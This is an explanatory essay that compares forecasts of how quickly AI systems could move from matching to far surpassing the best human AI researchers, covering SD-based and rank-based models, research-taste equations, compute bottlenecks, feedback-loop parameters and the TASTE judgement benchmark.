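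He starts with 20,000 AI researchers, each about as good as the tenth-best human in the field and working at 50 times human speed. The 50 is a guess built from other guesses: a factor of 3 for never resting, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination and 2 for using quicker models on easier work, rounded down from 60. A company could use a tenfold gain to run more copies, to run them faster or to make them abler. Greenblatt thinks it could do some of each:

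| | At the start | Each tenfold gain | After six gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | × 3 | about 15 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | × 1.25 | about 190 times |
| Ability in AI research, compared with the best human | 0.5 SD below | + 1.2 SD | 6.7 SD above |
| Ability in other research, compared with the best human | 1 SD below | + 1.2 SD | 6.2 SD above |

He rounds this to 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, each about 6 SD above the best humans. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 SD above the median, so these systems would be about 11 SD above the median.

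The evidence for 1.2 SD per tenfold increase in effective compute is thin. Greenblatt compared two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams with known human scores. GPT-4 did better by 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of a graduate school entrance exam, 1.2 on the law school entrance exam and 1.9 on a calculus exam. The average improvement was 1.2 SD. GPT-4 used 10 to 30 times more effective compute, so this implies about 0.8 to 1.2 SD per tenfold increase. Gains of about 1 SD per model on Codeforces also supported his estimate. He got much higher figures from the link between brain size and IQ (2 to 6 SD) and from a Go program (2 to 4 SD), and raised his estimate slightly because of them.

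A standard deviation among law school exam takers isn't the same as one among AI researchers, and Greenblatt acknowledges that he mixes the two. If researchers differ less than exam takers do, the same improvement would move an AI system further up the scale of researchers. But that assumes exam skill carries over to research, which is doubtful.

Greenblatt also tried a method that needs no exams. He estimates that the best few employees at an AI company are about 3 SD above the median employee. If AI systems take two years to cover that gap at today's pace of progress, five years of progress would add 2.5 times as much, or 7.5 SD. If they take three years, five years would add 5 SD. This could eventually be the better method, but nobody can use it until AI systems have covered most of the gap.

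### Ranks or standard deviations?

Greenblatt considers a second model, in which each tenfold gain in effective compute improves an AI system's rank by a factor of 20, for example from the 2,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best. He measures ability beyond first place by how many Earths it would take to produce one person that good. Six tenfold gains improve the rank by a factor of $20^6$, or 64 million. A system that started as the 100th-best in its field would end up as good as the best person across 640,000 Earths.

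That sounds extreme, but on a normal curve it's only about 2 SD above the best person on one Earth. Being 11 SD above the median would mean being the best on about $3 \times 10^{21}$ Earths. The two models diverge because the share of people above a given level falls faster and faster as the level rises, roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, where $z$ is the number of SDs above the median. A fixed improvement in rank is therefore worth fewer SDs the higher a system already is:

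| SDs above the median before a tenfold gain | Gain in the ranking model | Gain in the SD model | Improvement in rank that the SD model implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 SD | 1.2 SD | 11-fold |
| 3 | 0.8 SD | 1.2 SD | 100-fold |
| 5 | 0.55 SD | 1.2 SD | 1,000-fold |
| 7 | 0.4 SD | 1.2 SD | 11,000-fold |

The two models make nearly the same predictions for ordinary professionals, so data from that range can't show which is right. Greenblatt thinks the ranking model may fit better near the top of the human range, because AI systems have moved through it more slowly than the SD model predicts. He prefers the SD model above the human range. He expects the best Go program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, which is more progress than the ranking model would usually allow.

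He also doubts that any human could be more than about 7 to 9 SD above the median of a profession, because brains have physical limits. If he is right, nobody could be at 11 SD, and the figure is only an extrapolation from people who exist. Like an IQ of 200, it doesn't show what difference the extra SDs would make unless someone ties them to an outcome with its own units.

### What is good research judgement worth?

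AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario *AI 2027*, provides such an outcome in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model separates coding from research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The forum post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* divides taste into choosing a problem and choosing how to attack it. In the model, someone with twice the taste makes twice as much progress from the same experiments.

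The model gives the median researcher at a leading AI company a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SD higher, a taste of 3.7. In between and beyond, taste grows exponentially:

$$T(z) = 3.7^{\,z/3.1}$$

Each SD multiplies taste by about 1.53. The model therefore assumes accelerating returns.

The AI Futures Project defines a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median. On this scale, the best human is 3.1 SD above the median and has 3.7 times the median taste. A superintelligent researcher would therefore be 3 × 3.1 = 9.3 SD above the median, and its taste would be $3.7^3$ (about 50) times the median and about 14 times the best human's.

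The figure of 3.7 is close to the result of an earlier survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, and 3.25 times for taste alone. Neither kind of company exists, so the answers were guesses. People also judge which colleagues are best partly by their successes, which depend in part on luck and good projects, so the gap probably looks bigger than it is.

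Lifland has since pointed to 12 survey responses that put the gain per SD between the 90th percentile and the top at about the same as between the median and the top. This supports an exponential curve within the human range, but it can't support the curve at 9 SD, and Lifland warned against putting much weight on it. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who summarized the model, said he had no idea whether someone 9 SD above the median would have ideas 50 times as good. He also suspected that the model undervalues the very best people, because it averages taste across a company when a few of the best people set the direction for everyone else.

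AI Futures Project says that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of when coding will be automated more than its forecast of what happens afterward.

### How wide is the path?

These estimates can be combined to give the width of the path from matching the best human researcher to clearly surpassing them. Suppose that "clearly surpassing" means having ten times the best human's taste. If each SD multiplies taste by $m$, and each tenfold gain in effective compute adds $s$ SDs, the number of tenfold gains needed is

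$$n = \frac{\ln 10}{s \ln m}$$

| Each SD multiplies taste by | SDs needed | Tenfold gains at 0.6 SD each | At 1.2 SD each | At 2.4 SD each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10.3 | 17.2 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 1.53 (AI Futures Model) | 5.5 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, the entries in the last three columns can be read as years, ranging from under 1.5 to 17. At Greenblatt's pace of six tenfold gains in a year, the middle entry of 4.5 would take nine months. The evidence easily allows doubling or halving both inputs, which would change the answer more than switching between most rival forecasts.

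The choice of target matters just as much. If the target is only twice the best human's taste, an AI system needs 30% as many gains, or 1.4 for the middle entry.

Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the distance in years of human work instead. They assumed that people would have done the equivalent of 10 years of research by the time AI matched a median company researcher, and that it would take them 5 more to match the best one. Going from 10 to 15 years is 0.58 of a doubling. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far again, so reaching that level takes another 1.17 doublings:

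$$15 \times 2^{1.17} - 15 \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

If the first gap took people 10 years instead of 5, the second would take them 60. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. They expected AI systems, which would work much faster than people, to close that gap in about four months.

### Do returns continue past the best human?

Every entry in the table assumes that $m$ stays the same above the human range. Suppose instead that the first SD above the best human multiplies taste by 1.53, but the logarithm of the gain shrinks by 10% with each further SD. A system 6.2 SD above the best human would then have 7.6 times the best human's taste instead of 14. If the logarithm shrinks by 30% per SD, taste can never exceed about four times the best human's, so no amount of effective compute would produce a tenfold advantage. Differences between existing researchers couldn't reveal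 either kind of flattening, because both begin above the human range.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI system at the limits of intelligence would have at least 1,000 times the research taste of the best human. They argue that the human distribution shows no sign of levelling off at the top, and that it would be odd if the best living researcher were just below the maximum. They add that a world with a million times as many people would probably produce someone clearly better than today's best, and that evolution has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible designs for a mind.

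Like the similar argument about brains, this counts against a ceiling exactly at the human maximum. It is much weaker evidence for a factor of 1,000, which depends on a rule of thumb that the unknown part of a distribution is about as large as the known part. Zener's model of chemists' publication rates puts upper limits on skills, which is another reason for caution. Greenblatt sees large returns near the top among AI researchers, but still thinks it plausible that returns diminish sharply only a little beyond the human range. Lifland says the AI Futures Model also limits taste, so its growth eventually falls below the exponential.

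### Can judgement make up for scarce computing power?

AI research consists largely of experiments, which use computing power. If a company's researchers think 30 times as fast but its hardware stays the same, they have a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. To estimate how much this would slow research, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because research at leading companies needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Researchers who think 30 times as fast would then make progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22).

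They added a factor of 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then subtracted something because copies of one system share the same blind spots, which gave about 26. When they instead multiplied the separate benefits of fewer bugs, smaller experiments, better priorities and so on, they got 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. A survey of five people at AI companies pointed to 24, and they settled on 25. The two methods that agreed both relied on the same guess about the value of better researchers.

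*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes the opposite extreme and assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on the compute available for experiments. Under this assumption, better researchers make no difference, and AI systems can't speed up their own development without more hardware. The paper assumes this partly for simplicity, so it isn't evidence that the assumption is true. The AI Futures Model falls in between. Kwa reports that its 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, with the same compute, is 2 to 201 times.

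Better research taste can compensate for the shortage because it makes each experiment more informative. Faster thinking can at most double the pace of a project that spends half its time on experiments. But if AI chose experiments that were five times as informative, progress would be five times as fast, even if thinking and experiments took as long as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this argument against people who expect the slowest stage of research to limit overall progress. They also expect AI researchers to cut failing experiments short, run smaller experiments, and switch to questions that need less compute.

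However, researchers develop taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and as a field moves on, their old taste becomes a poorer guide to new problems. *You can't skip exploration*, a forum post, describes research output as the result of learning how the world behaves, which depends on how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each one, and how well they choose them. An AI system could start with everything in the published literature, but it would probably need a steady supply of new results to keep its taste far above the human level. If so, compute limits both how useful taste is and how fast it can improve.

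AI could also transform research without reaching superhuman taste. Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) leaves taste out. In the model, people do whatever work AI can't yet do, so when AI has taken over 99% of the tasks, the same staff can put 100 times as much effort into the remaining 1%. The model predicts 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa spent only about 15 hours building the model and writing it up, and its inputs are educated guesses. Still, it shows that a forecast of very fast progress needn't assume steep returns to ability.

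### Do ideas get harder to find faster than AI improves?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that many fields need ever more research effort to sustain the same rate of progress. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each improvement makes the next one harder, and better AI researchers may only offset the growing difficulty.

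The AI Futures Model represents this with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S^{1-\beta} R$$

Here $S$ is the efficiency of AI software, $R$ is research effort, and $\beta$ is how quickly ideas get harder to find. To keep $S$ growing at a constant rate, $R$ must rise in proportion to $S^\beta$. Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about 4.2 times, so $\beta$ for chips was roughly 4.2 ÷ 21 = 0.2. Ideas about chips got much harder to find, but each doubling of density required only about 15% more research effort.

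In AI research, progress also improves the researcher. If compute is fixed and taste rises in proportion to $S^\mu$, the growth rate of $S$ is proportional to $S^{\mu-\beta}$. Progress then accelerates if $\mu$ is greater than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. AI Futures Project's median values are 0.248 for $\mu$ and 0.315 for $\beta$, so each doubling of research speed takes

$$2^{\beta/\mu - 1} = 2^{0.27} \approx 1.2$$

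times as long as the one before. The feedback loop is real but fades without more compute. In 38% of the group's simulations, though, the doublings get faster.

The returns to human ability enter this forecast through $\mu$. AI Futures Project's value implies that each tenfold gain adds about 1.35 SD of taste, close to Greenblatt's 1.2. Both estimates draw on how fast earlier AI systems moved through the human range, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. With Greenblatt's 1.2 SD, $\mu$ is 0.22. It would exceed 0.315, the threshold for the loop to sustain itself, if a top researcher's taste were worth 6.5 times the median's instead of 3.7, or if each tenfold gain added 1.7 SD. Either change is well within the error of surveys with eight or twelve respondents, so they can't show whether the loop sustains itself.

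Davidson and Houlden, writing for Forethought, disagree. They think there is about a 60% chance that software progress would accelerate if AI did all the research. This depends on $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Each doubling of efficiency would take $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the last, so progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1. Their median for $r$ is 1.2, which means each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. But their range is 0.4 to 3.6, so each doubling could take anywhere from 2.8 to 0.6 times as long as the last. They think software could improve by a factor of between $10^6$ and $10^{16}$ before it reaches its limits.

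The same measure for AI Futures Project's median case is 0.248 ÷ 0.315, or about 0.8. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Forethought counts extra copies of AI researchers as well as more capable ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that Forethought's method misses some progress, because it mainly measures how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, and old algorithms may not be able to produce some new abilities at any scale. But their later model gave slower progress than their first, mostly because AI taste had improved more slowly in the historical data than they had assumed. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a roughly 20% chance that progress would be faster than in their original median scenario.

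Progress can still be fast if the loop fades, because companies keep adding hardware. Lifland thinks there is a 60% chance that AI systems would go from fully automating coding to being far better than the best humans at virtually everything in under three years, and a 30% chance that this would take less than one. Both figures are higher than the model's estimates because he adjusted them for AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. Others are more doubtful about acceleration. METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten people with excellent forecasting records how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters.

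### Are AI systems on the path yet?

AI systems already do a lot of research work, but they did worse than experienced researchers in the best direct test of their judgement. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers agreed with the choice 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and no other leading model did clearly better than guessing.

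Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, so some of the gap may close with more computation. Some of the gap also came from models favouring proposals that closely answered the question they had been written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the affected pairs rose by 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 of them.

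The test scores models against researchers' opinions, but before the discussions and the selection of confident answers, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. An AI system with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks whenever it disagreed with them, so this kind of test can't detect superhuman taste. Detecting it would require results from carrying out the proposals.

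Taste may improve sooner in research with results that a computer can check. One *TASTE* author expects developers to build tests for that kind of judgement and train models to do well on them, while judgement about harder-to-check questions lags behind. Much of AI research is easy to check, because a computer can measure whether a training method lowers a model's error rate. The distance from typical to superhuman ability could therefore be short in AI research and much longer in safety research or philosophy.

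Evidence from whole projects is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI agents had done all the engineering on research questions from two unpublished papers, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the pattern fits the split between coding and taste. Anthropic reported in September that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading it.

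AI raises the value of research by less than one might expect from these shares. In a survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR asked about value separately from speed because people may use AI to finish many quick tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. These estimates are self-reported and describe people working with AI. The survey doesn't estimate how many SDs a tenfold gain in effective compute adds to research ability or how much extra progress each of those SDs brings, which are the two numbers that set the width of the path.
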